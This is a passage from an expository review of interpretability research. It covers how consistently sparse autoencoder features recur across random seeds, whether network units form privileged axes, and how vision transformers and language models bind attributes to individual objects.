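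Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features, and larger ones trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had good descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in another run was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful way to divide up the model's activity rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

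In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 96 seeds on a layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments or punctuation, and stable ones to phrases and broader meanings.

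The weekday circle shows how directions can change between runs while the underlying code stays the same. One run might learn features that point to Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and another might learn features that point in between, but both sets would cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

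In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from different runs occupied similar subspaces. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the subspaces span roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length. Still, the experiment with known directions shows that the mechanism can work.

The type of autoencoder also matters:

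| Autoencoder for GPT-2 | Active features | Variation rebuilt | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from features that had recurred across many runs. After brief further training, these autoencoders reconstructed the network's activity nearly as well as ordinary ones.

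Different runs can agree on features that are wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Runs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection had used the same seed, so an earlier finding that features match between neighbouring layers probably depended on that shared seed.

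A dictionary's features can still resemble their random starting directions after training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. Features that matched one of the network's own neurons were almost perpendicular to their starting directions. The other features had a typical cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, and many stayed above 0.8.

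Stability across seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that reappeared with a new seed fell sharply, but the descriptions could still score well. A good description is therefore weak evidence that the network learned a concept if the feature doesn't reappear with a new seed.

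### Whether causal tests settle the matter

Researchers choose the labels, but the effect of changing the network's activity doesn't depend on those labels. In the gorilla experiment, changing activity along the probe's direction for sex had a much larger effect than changing it along random directions, which is hard to explain if the concept existed only in the observer's interpretation.

Such experiments leave some doubt about whether a direction has the right name. Adding the "basketball" direction might make a network more likely to answer "basketball" even if the direction stands for "orange". Barez and colleagues therefore recommend three checks: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects only that concept. The third check is the most useful here, because an "orange" direction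 should also raise the scores for traffic cones.

Success in causal tests is weaker evidence for a whole dictionary of features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained baseline autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B with a fixed random encoder, a fixed random decoder, or a random decoder that could change only slightly. On a test of precise edits to the model's knowledge, the baselines scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. They also came close on how well their features could be described (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding single features that match known concepts (0.69 against 0.72).

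The third version is less random than it sounds, because its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can therefore reach an overlap of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction in Gemma-2-2B. In the other two versions, half of the autoencoder could still learn. The baselines show that quite different dictionaries can pass the same tests, but not that learning is unnecessary.

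Counting the features that affect the output doesn't help either. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), 328 features of a trained autoencoder had an effect above a fixed threshold. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one raised the number to 3,040, because nearly every feature was then active.

### Agreement between networks

Two networks trained separately have different weights, so a concept that appears in both is unlikely to be an accident of one of them. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, that networks must develop a universal set of concepts to perform certain tasks. Barez and colleagues list several studies that found shared features by training one crosscoder on the activity of different models. The map of the night sky is another code that many models share.

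But agreement between trained networks must also be compared with agreement between untrained ones. Two untrained networks given the same text could both have a feature for "cheese" because both preserve the identity of the word. Agreement is better evidence when the shared structure goes beyond the input words, as the positions of stars do. Even then, it may show only that the networks learned the same regularities from similar data, and people may still name those regularities incorrectly.

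### Having no concepts and having unidentified ones

A network may have concepts even if a method can't identify them. Korznikov and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder rebuilt about 71% of the variation. Although all the directions were present in the data, three of the autoencoders recovered only 7% to 9% of them, mostly the common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

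Random transformers show the opposite error, in which a method finds well-described features that training did not produce. Most of the evidence against autoencoders therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the method's dictionary is not an inventory of a network's concepts.

Changing the network is one way to make its concepts identifiable. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that further trains a language model together with its autoencoder, while keeping the dictionary's directions perpendicular. Each activation vector can then be broken down in only one way, for the same reason as in the earlier bound on overlap. However, this identifies concepts only in the altered network, and the original may have used different ones.

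## Do a network's own axes matter?

A layer with 256 units describes each picture with 256 numbers, but the same information could be expressed along other axes. A random rotation of the axes replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of units and leaves the distances between activation vectors unchanged. The layer has **privileged axes** if its units match concepts better than these mixtures do. If the mixtures match concepts just as well, single units have no special status, and a "snow unit" is just a direction that happens to lie along an axis.

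### When a rotation can be undone

In a network with no nonlinear steps, nothing could make the axes special. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the example of two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂. If you rotate the first layer's output by a matrix O, the second layer can undo the rotation:

$$W_2\,O^{-1}\,(O\,W_1 x) = W_2 W_1 x$$

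The network's output is the same for every O, so a unit in the first layer could stand for anything.

A ReLU between the layers prevents this. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if you first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, you get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because neither number is negative. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes before a ReLU can be undone after it. Only reordering the units and multiplying each one by a positive number can be undone. Without a nonlinearity, any invertible linear mixture of the units could be. The ReLU therefore singles out the unit axes, but this doesn't establish whether concepts lie along them.

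Retraining the later layers doesn't restore the accuracy lost by rotating earlier ones. Brown and colleagues took a small image network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated its first layer before the ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on. The error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights.

Rotating a layer's output *after* the ReLU loses no information, because the next layer begins with a weighted sum and can undo the rotation. Most of the experiments below rotate activity in this way, so they test only whether concepts line up with individual units.

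Transformers contain both kinds of layer. Each MLP neuron passes through its own nonlinear step, but no such step acts on the entries of the **residual stream**, the running list of numbers that every block reads from and adds its results to. There is therefore a strong architectural reason to expect privileged axes among MLP neurons and a much weaker one in the residual stream. This may be why Arora and colleagues needed so many more units when they counted after the MLP's mixing step.

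### Random directions in image networks

The first experiments suggested that the axes don't matter. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the pictures of handwritten digits that most activated each unit of a network. The pictures for one unit had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom. But the pictures whose activations had the largest projections on a random direction looked just as similar, and the same was true of AlexNet on ImageNet photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and not in the individual units.

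They judged the similarity by eye, however, and looked only at the strongest responses. Suppose that unit A responds only to cups and unit B only to balls, with strengths spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Compare unit A with the direction (0.8, 0.6):

| | Unit A | Direction (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cups | 0.5 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Balls | 0 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The top pictures in both columns are all cups. But a threshold of 0.4 on the direction, low enough to include every cup, also includes two thirds of the balls.

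Bau and colleagues therefore used Network Dissection, which scores each unit on a whole set of photographs. When they randomly rotated the axes of the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, the number of different concepts that matched at least one axis fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), shows how Szegedy and colleagues could have missed this. One mixture of units looked like a consistent head detector in the pictures that activated it most, but across the whole dataset it overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did.

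A random rotation is a weak baseline, though. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction gives each unit a typical weight of only 1/16, so it mixes small contributions from many units. The result shows that units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures do, but a well-chosen mixture could still match a concept better than any single unit.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on networks with and without a ReLU. ResNet-50, a common image network, is built from blocks that add their output to their input, with a ReLU after the addition. Its axes matched fewer concepts as the rotation increased. In a version trained without this ReLU, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer network that also has no ReLU at that point, the rotated axes matched more concepts than the units did.

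The two versions of ResNet-50 are the better comparison, because ConvNeXt differs in other ways too. Their results fit the argument about the ReLU. But the networks without the ReLU had far fewer units that matched any concept to begin with, so their units had less of an advantage to lose.

### Whether separately trained networks share axes

Researchers can also compare the axes of two networks without naming any concepts. A unit's "tuning" is its pattern of responses across a set of inputs. If axes are arbitrary, there is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to end up with units that have similar tuning.

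The simplest score pairs each unit in one network with the most similar unit in the other and averages the correlations. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that a wide network would look similar to almost anything by this score. Suppose network X has three units, network Y has three quite different ones, and network Z has copies of all six. Every unit in X and Y has an exact copy in Z, so Z scores 1 with both, although X and Y have nothing in common.

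Their own score makes every unit count:

$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}$$

Here r_ij is the correlation between unit i in one network and unit j in the other, and P_ij is the weight given to that pair. The weights for each unit in a network of N units must sum to 1/N. Half of Z's units have no counterpart in X, so X and Z now score 0.5.

Khosla and Williams used this score on pairs of image networks while gradually rotating the axes of one network in each pair. The match was best with no rotation and worsened as the rotation increased. This held for networks with different starting weights, architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and training pictures. They add that most hidden units have no recognisable meaning, so networks can share axes that nobody can name.

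Godfrey and colleagues tested how closely units match across networks by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. At the join, they could only reorder the units and scale them by positive numbers. The original networks were about 91% accurate, and the joined ones lost less than about 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. When the join could be any linear map, the joined networks lost almost no accuracy. So matching units accounts for much of the difference between the networks, but some of what they share is spread over mixtures of units.

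A result from Brown and colleagues seems to contradict this. They matched the units of ResNet20 networks one to one and found that two untrained networks usually matched better than two trained ones. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the match between trained networks. They concluded that a network needs suitable axes, but that training doesn't lead every network to the same ones.

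The two studies used different baselines. Khosla and Williams compared a trained network with a rotated copy of itself, while Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones. If the matched correlation were 0.6 before training, 0.4 after training and 0.3 after training and rotation (the numbers are invented), both findings would be true.

Brown and colleagues also copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from fresh random weights. The later units of the two networks then matched much better. This happened with ConvNeXt and with image transformers. Both have residual connections, which might carry the early layers' axes forward.

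### Axes in language models

The residual stream of a language model is a hard case for the view that units are special, because the ReLU argument doesn't apply to it. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the residual streams of 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters, from six families including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and the non-transformer Mamba.

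Their method compares a model's axes with a set of targets, which can be the units of another model, small regions of the human brain (voxels) or properties of words and sentences:

1. For each target, find the single axis whose activity correlates most strongly with it, ignoring the sign.
2. Measure the correlation for that pair on new sentences or words, and average over the targets.
3. Rotate the axes and repeat both steps.

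The researchers varied the rotation gradually by taking fractional powers Q^α of a random rotation Q, where α = 0 keeps the model's own axes and α = 1 applies the full rotation. If Q turned a two-unit layer by 40 degrees, Q^0.5 would turn it by 20. They also trained a rotation to maximize the score, which gave an estimate of the highest score possible with any set of perpendicular axes.

Scores fell with rotation for every kind of target:

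| Target | Own axes minus random axes | Models whose own axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Units of another language model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Right or wrong category ("caterpillars, and other insects/gems") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
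| Ratings of words on six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of words for emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The differences are consistent but small. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 with random ones. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed matched better overall, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation by about as much as it did for other pairs.

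The brain data came from people who read the sentences in a scanner. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (a 17% drop) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (27%) in the other. The correlations were very weak even before rotation. Noise in the scans doesn't fully explain this, because the voxels' responses repeated well enough between sessions that a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of roughly 0.5.

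The trained rotation beat the models' own axes in all 12 models and for every target. Across all the voxels in the brain's language areas, random axes scored 0.037 in the first experiment, the models' own axes 0.044 and the trained axes 0.057. The models' own axes were about a third of the way from random to trained. The trained axes had a much larger lead on the properties of words and sentences, where they averaged 0.59 to 0.78. De Varda and colleagues call the models' own axes "partially canonical".

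For a property such as grammaticality, the trained rotation only has to align one axis with the property, much like a linear probe. The large lead therefore mostly shows that a probe predicts the property better than the best single unit does. One rotation shared across all 16 word and sentence tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each task. But those tasks involve only 23 quantities, and each model has hundreds of axes to assign to them.

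A model's own axes can match a concept better than random axes but less well than ideal ones. Suppose a concept's direction in a layer of 768 units has a weight of 0.3 on one unit and small weights on the others. That unit's overlap with the direction is 0.3. The best of 768 randomly rotated axes would typically have an overlap of about 0.12, and an axis trained for the concept could reach 1.

Small groups of units seem to represent properties better than single units do. De Varda and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of units to each property and measured how unevenly the weights were distributed. In every model, a few units carried more of the total weight than a few randomly rotated axes did. The researchers suggest that such concentrated codes may interfere less with each other, but they did not test this.

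Most of the effect comes from training. In pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, the average advantage over random axes was 0.003 before training, which could be chance, and 0.014 at the end. This advantage grew at all five model sizes, mostly late in training. In the larger models, the raw match between the two networks peaked early, dropped and only partly recovered, but the advantage over rotated axes kept growing. The match between networks can therefore decline while their axes become less arbitrary, which supports the reconciliation of the two image-network studies.

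### How people judge units and learned directions

*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports three experiments, with 560 online participants, on whether people can tell what a unit or direction responds to. Overlap scores and correlations don't measure this. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine.

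The researchers started with 80 units from ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and used a method called CRAFT to break the layer's activity for those pictures into a few directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. One unit in Inception V3 responds to both apples and sport. For a unit like that, the chosen direction might cover only the apples, and the nine pictures would then look more alike.

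People chose correctly more often with directions than with units in all three experiments, and the advantage was greater in deeper layers. The second experiment made the task harder by taking both sets of nine pictures from similar classes where possible, to keep people from succeeding just by noticing that only one set showed monkeys. People still did better with directions, although the researchers say they only partly removed this shortcut.

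They also removed each unit or direction from the activity and measured how far the network's score for its chosen class fell. Removing directions generally lowered the score more. This comparison somewhat favours directions, because a direction can span many units, so removing it may change more of the layer than removing one unit.

*Local vs distributed representations* acknowledges that the task measures whether a set of pictures looks coherent. A participant can group the pictures correctly without being able to say what they have in common. The method also favours coherence because it picks out the dominant pattern among a unit's top pictures. Even so, learned directions gave people clearer sets to work from, which is useful to anyone who wants to understand a network by looking at pictures.

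### Why the results differ

The results seem to conflict partly because the studies compared units with different things. Bau and colleagues compared them with random mixtures, while the experiments with people compared them with learned mixtures. Units can do better than random mixtures but worse than learned ones, as they do in the language models.

The nonlinearity explains why removing a ReLU from ResNet-50 also removed the units' advantage, but it can't explain why language models have slightly privileged axes in the residual stream. Network Dissection may have missed a similarly small effect in ResNet-50, because it counts only units whose overlap with a concept passes a threshold. De Varda and colleagues averaged correlations over many targets, which let them detect differences of about 0.02.

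The privileged axes in the residual stream might come from Adam, a widely used training procedure that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Suppose plain gradient descent would change two weights in the proportion 3 to 1. Adam's first step would instead change both by the same amount. If you rotate the axes so that the gradient descent step lies along one of them, Adam's first step goes in the same direction as that step. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, while the path of plain gradient descent does not.

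De Varda and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a way this could give the axes meaning. Adam adjusts the weights that carry the MLP neurons' output into the residual stream, among others. If an entry in the stream gets most of its input from a few neurons, it may inherit their tuning. Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Nelson Elhage and others that transformers can learn with a residual stream that has no preferred axes, so transformers probably don't need preferred axes to work.

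Vision networks seem to have more strongly privileged axes than language models. De Varda and colleagues cite 2026 work by Khosla and others in which the units of vision networks came much closer to the best possible axes. Language may require the same activity to represent grammar, meaning and context at once, which would leave less room for one axis per concept. But the vision networks also differed in architecture and training, and nobody has separated these explanations. The ConvNeXt result is even harder to explain, because neither the lack of a ReLU nor the effect of Adam would make a network's own axes worse than random ones.

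## Do networks represent individual objects or only kinds?

Some codes in trained networks, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, stand for individual objects. But the bridge appears so often in training data that a network can learn it the same way it learns a kind. The red car outside your house probably isn't in the training data. To represent that car as an individual, a network has to pick it out in a single picture and keep it separate from a similar red car parked behind it.

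A direction for "car" isn't enough for this. Suppose that six patches of a picture show parts of two cars. The direction has a high value at all six patches, and those values don't show which three belong to which car. Directions for attributes don't help if the network simply adds them up, because the sum

$$\text{red} + \text{car} + \text{blue} + \text{boat}$$

is the same for a red car and a blue boat as for a blue car and a red boat. The **binding problem** is how to record which parts and attributes belong together. Brains have to solve it too. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, mention Balint's syndrome, in which patients still perceive features but can no longer bind them into objects.

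### Comparing pairs of patches

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether two patches of a picture belong to the same object, a relation they call *IsSameObject*. Their probes compare pairs because an individual has no fixed label. A network might use +1 along some direction for one car and −1 for the other, but in the next picture it could be the other way round. What matters is whether two patches have the same code:

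| Patches | Codes | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the front car | +1, +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both from the rear car | −1, −1 | −2 | 1 |
| One from each car | +1, −1 | 0 | −1 |

No single threshold on the sum separates same-object pairs from different-object pairs, because 0 lies between −2 and 2. The product separates them easily. For activation vectors x and y, the corresponding probes are

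$$\text{linear: } \sigma(w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b), \qquad \text{quadratic: } \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability, and W holds a weight for each product of a unit in x and a unit in y. Transformers compute products of this kind themselves. In their attention steps, each patch produces a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and the product of one patch's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. A later layer could therefore use the same relation that the quadratic probe reads.

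The researchers trained the probes on ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. In their data, 72.6% of the pairs came from different objects, so a probe that always output "different" would be 72.6% accurate.

| Image transformer | What it learned to do | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching outputs for different views of a picture | 90.2% |
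| Supervised ViT-L | Predict ImageNet labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

MAE's score is little evidence of binding, because a crude rule that calls two patches the same object if their vectors are close enough scored 77.16%. All four models are transformers, so the differences between them suggest that binding depends on what a network learned to do and doesn't come automatically with the architecture.

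With 90.2% accuracy, the probe could still miss more than a third of the pairs that come from the same object. Those pairs are only 27.4% of the total, so this would happen if all of the probe's errors were on them.

In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe did much better than the linear one from the middle layers onward. It also did better than a probe that assigned each patch to a class, such as "car", and then compared the classes. So the activity distinguishes patches by more than the kind of object they show.

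### Identical cars

Li and colleagues also made a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe mostly grouped patches with their own car. In later layers, it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. For this picture, then, the network seems to shift from representing individuals to representing kinds.

A network can tell two identical cars apart only by their location. If two patches look the same and carry no position information, they have the same query and key, so attention gives both the same output. The researchers found that position became harder to read from late-layer activity, where the representations of the two cars merged.

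The network seems to use only a few dimensions to distinguish identical cars. The researchers took four identical red cars, each aligned with the patch grid in the same way, and subtracted the first car's patch vectors from the matching vectors in the other three. The differences formed three clusters along three directions. But position alone could produce such clusters. If every patch of the second car is ten patches to the right of its counterpart in the first, the differences will be similar even if the network never groups the patches into cars.

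To test whether the network uses the code, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that the probe uses and shuffled these parts among a picture's patches. To strengthen the code instead, they used the true outlines of the objects to replace each patch's part with the average for its object. They then retrained simple readouts to label each patch with a kind (semantic segmentation) or to outline each individual object (instance segmentation).

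| Layer 18 of DINOv2-Large | Intact | Half shuffled | All shuffled | Object averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with true kinds | 44.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% | 43.6% |
| Overlap with true individuals | 35.1% | 31.4% | 28.2% | 37.0% |
| DINO training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 | not measured |

Shuffling lowered the score for individuals by a fifth and the score for kinds by about a ninth. Inserting the averages raised the score for individuals and slightly lowered the score for kinds. Both results are consistent with a code that mainly represents individuals.

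However, shuffling also disrupts anything else in the same subspace, including position. To show that the damage comes from lost binding, the researchers would need to compare it with the damage from shuffling other subspaces of the same size. They say they have not established a causal relationship between binding and performance on such tasks. They found that attention in the middle layers was only weakly correlated with the probe's scores (0.16 and 0.20 in two examples), so binding can explain only a little of where attention goes.

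### How far binding reaches

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe could score well just by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a probe links two patches of one object at different distances. The results fit the formula

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where d is the distance in patches, λ is the range over which the link fades, and c is the level at which it stops fading. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on the COCO collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The probability was 0.69 for the nearest patches and 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart.

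On ADE20K, the probe's accuracy at a given distance between patches was nearly the same for objects of different sizes, so the decline depends on distance and not on object size. The probe correctly linked 97.5% of pairs on the smallest objects (2 to 4 patches) but only 61.6% on the largest (64 or more), because large objects contain more distant pairs.

The floor of 0.43 is hard to interpret. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probe with no information would give every pair a probability of 0.5. At long range, the probe therefore rates two patches of one object as slightly more likely to belong to different objects than to the same one. The floor would still be evidence of binding if the probe gave lower values to equally distant patches of different objects, but Singal doesn't report that comparison.

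The decline might also be partly due to how the probe was trained. In most pictures, patches of the same object are closer together than patches of different objects. If a probe can read positions from the activity, it will do better in training by favouring "same" for nearby patches and "different" for distant ones. Singal found the decline with three types of probe, but all three learned from pairs sampled in the same way. Training on pairs matched for distance would test this explanation better. Singal leaves the cause open and lists positional information as one candidate.

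The probe was also less accurate at telling apart objects of the same kind. It classified two objects as different 12 to 13 percentage points less often when they were from the same class than when they were from different classes. Matching the pairs for distance or object size hardly changed this gap. A rule based only on the similarity of the vectors had a gap of about 5 to 6 points, so similarity explains less than half of the effect. On COCO, the probe's gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches.

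These results don't clearly support the idea that the last layers merge individuals into kinds. In DINOv2, the same-class gap was largest in the middle of the network, at 13.5 points, and fell to 4.0 points at the last layer. Li and colleagues found their evidence for merging in pictures of red cars, while Singal measured many photographs but only four layers per model.

The two papers use "linear probe" for different things. Li and colleagues' linear probe adds up weighted unit values from the two patches. Singal's multiplies each unit's value in one patch by its value in the other, then adds up the weighted products. Li and colleagues call this a diagonal quadratic probe, so Singal's "linear" probe can succeed where theirs fails. Singal also describes the earlier paper as showing that *IsSameObject* is linearly decodable, which is misleading because that paper's linear probe did much worse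 than its quadratic one.

There is still good evidence that image transformers carry information about which nearby patches belong together, but it doesn't show that all the patches of an object share one tag. If they did, the two ends of a bus would match each other as well as two neighbouring patches do.

Local links could still pick out a whole bus if they joined each patch to its neighbours and stopped at the edge of the bus. You could then follow them from one end to the other. Two of Singal's findings give this view some support. Partly hidden objects were bound as well as others of the same size, and the probe linked a part, such as a handle, to the rest of its mug as readily as it linked patches within the mug. But something in the network would have to follow the links, and neither paper tests whether anything does.

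### Networks built to separate objects

A network can also have a separate place for each object by design. The best-known method is Slot Attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. It gives the network a fixed number of vectors called **slots**, which compete for the patches of a picture:

1. Start each slot with a random vector.
2. Score how well each patch matches each slot, and let each patch divide a total weight of 1 among the slots.
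3. Update each slot using the weighted average of the patches it received.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

If s_ik is the match between patch i and slot k, the weight is

$$w_{ik} = \frac{e^{s_{ik}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Suppose a patch matches slot A with a score of 2 and slot B with a score of 0. Slot A gets 0.88 of the patch and slot B gets 0.12. After the update, slot A may resemble the patch more closely. If slot A's score rises to 3 and slot B's stays at 0, slot A's share rises to 0.95. The weights for each patch must add up to 1, so one slot's share can grow only if the others' combined share shrinks.

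A second network then rebuilds the picture from the slots, which allows the whole system to be trained without labels. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes several successors, including SAVi, which uses motion in videos to keep a slot on the same object from frame to frame, and DINOSAUR, which rebuilds the features of a pretrained DINO network instead of the pixels.

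Slots let a network represent individual objects separately. Two identical cars can each have their own slot, even if the slots contain nearly the same description, and a later step can apply the same rule of motion to each. But the number of slots is fixed, so two objects in a crowded scene may have to share one.

Researchers have claimed that such networks need less training data, generalise better and help to identify causal mechanisms. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) found a consistent lack of evidence for the claims about data and causal mechanisms. Most papers instead measure how well the slots divide up a picture, and ordinary segmentation models do better on that task. The table shows results on Movi-E, a set of artificial scenes with 11 to 23 objects each.

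| Method | Uses slots | Grouping of object pixels | Fit of outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | yes | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | yes | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | yes | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | no | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| Segment Anything (SAM) | no | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models had never trained on Movi scenes, but they had learned from pictures with outlined objects. The slot methods had to discover objects without outlines. The comparison therefore shows which method to use when outlines are available, but not whether slots are a good way to discover objects without outlines.

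Outlines can replace slots in some tasks. Rubinstein and colleagues cut out each object, encoded it separately and classified only the main one. On ImageNet-D, a test set of pictures with misleading backgrounds, this gave 78.5% accuracy with HQES outlines and 71.5% with FT-DINOSAUR outlines. Choosing the main object is still a problem, though. One of their two selection methods picks the cutout with the highest classifier confidence in the correct label, which requires already knowing that label.

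Cutting out objects also leaves the surrounding program to represent individuals. Cutouts of two identical cars on a plain grey background would produce the same activation vector. The cars count as two objects only because the program keeps two cutouts and records where each came from.

Li and colleagues suggest that better training could strengthen the binding already present in image transformers, so that they would not need slots. Singal's results make this look harder for large objects and for crowds of objects of the same kind. DINOSAUR combines the two approaches by using slots to group features from a pretrained network.

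### Binding in language models

Language models face the same problem whenever a text mentions two things of one kind. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, the model has to match each person with the right country, and it can't have learned these pairings in training.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add a **binding ID**, a vector that works as a tag, to the activity at both words of a pair:

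$$\text{person} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{country} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here e is the person, a is the country and k is the number of the pair. "Alice" and "France" have the tags for pair 0, and "Bob" and "Thailand" the tags for pair 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag has the same number as Bob's. The tag on "France" depends on whom France is paired with, unlike a chunk for "France", which would recur wherever the word appears.

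To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between the tags for the two pairs, then used it to swap the tags in LLaMA-30b. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

| Change | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
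| Change the countries by random vectors of the same length | 98% | 100% |

After the swap, the model nearly always gave the other person's country. If the swap had only disrupted the model, it would have been right about half the time. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers, which would be hard to explain if the intervention had just damaged the activity. These results are much stronger causal evidence than the shuffling experiment gives for image transformers.

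The tags also worked across tasks, though less well. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in a version with three pairs, the model was right 88% of the time with tags from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 31% (about chance) with random vectors. They found binding IDs in all the sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia models they tested. They also found one question-answering task in which the model binds in another way.

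It is less clear that a binding ID stands for an individual, because it may just mean "second in the list". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and changing the activity there affects which attribute the model retrieves. Feng and Steinhardt had found that moving the stored vectors to new positions hardly changed the answers. The two results are compatible, because a binding ID that means "second" would still be in the vectors after the move.

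Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order is only part of the story. In one example, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. In another text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer shows what the activity contained:

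| Mechanism | What the copied activity picks out | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

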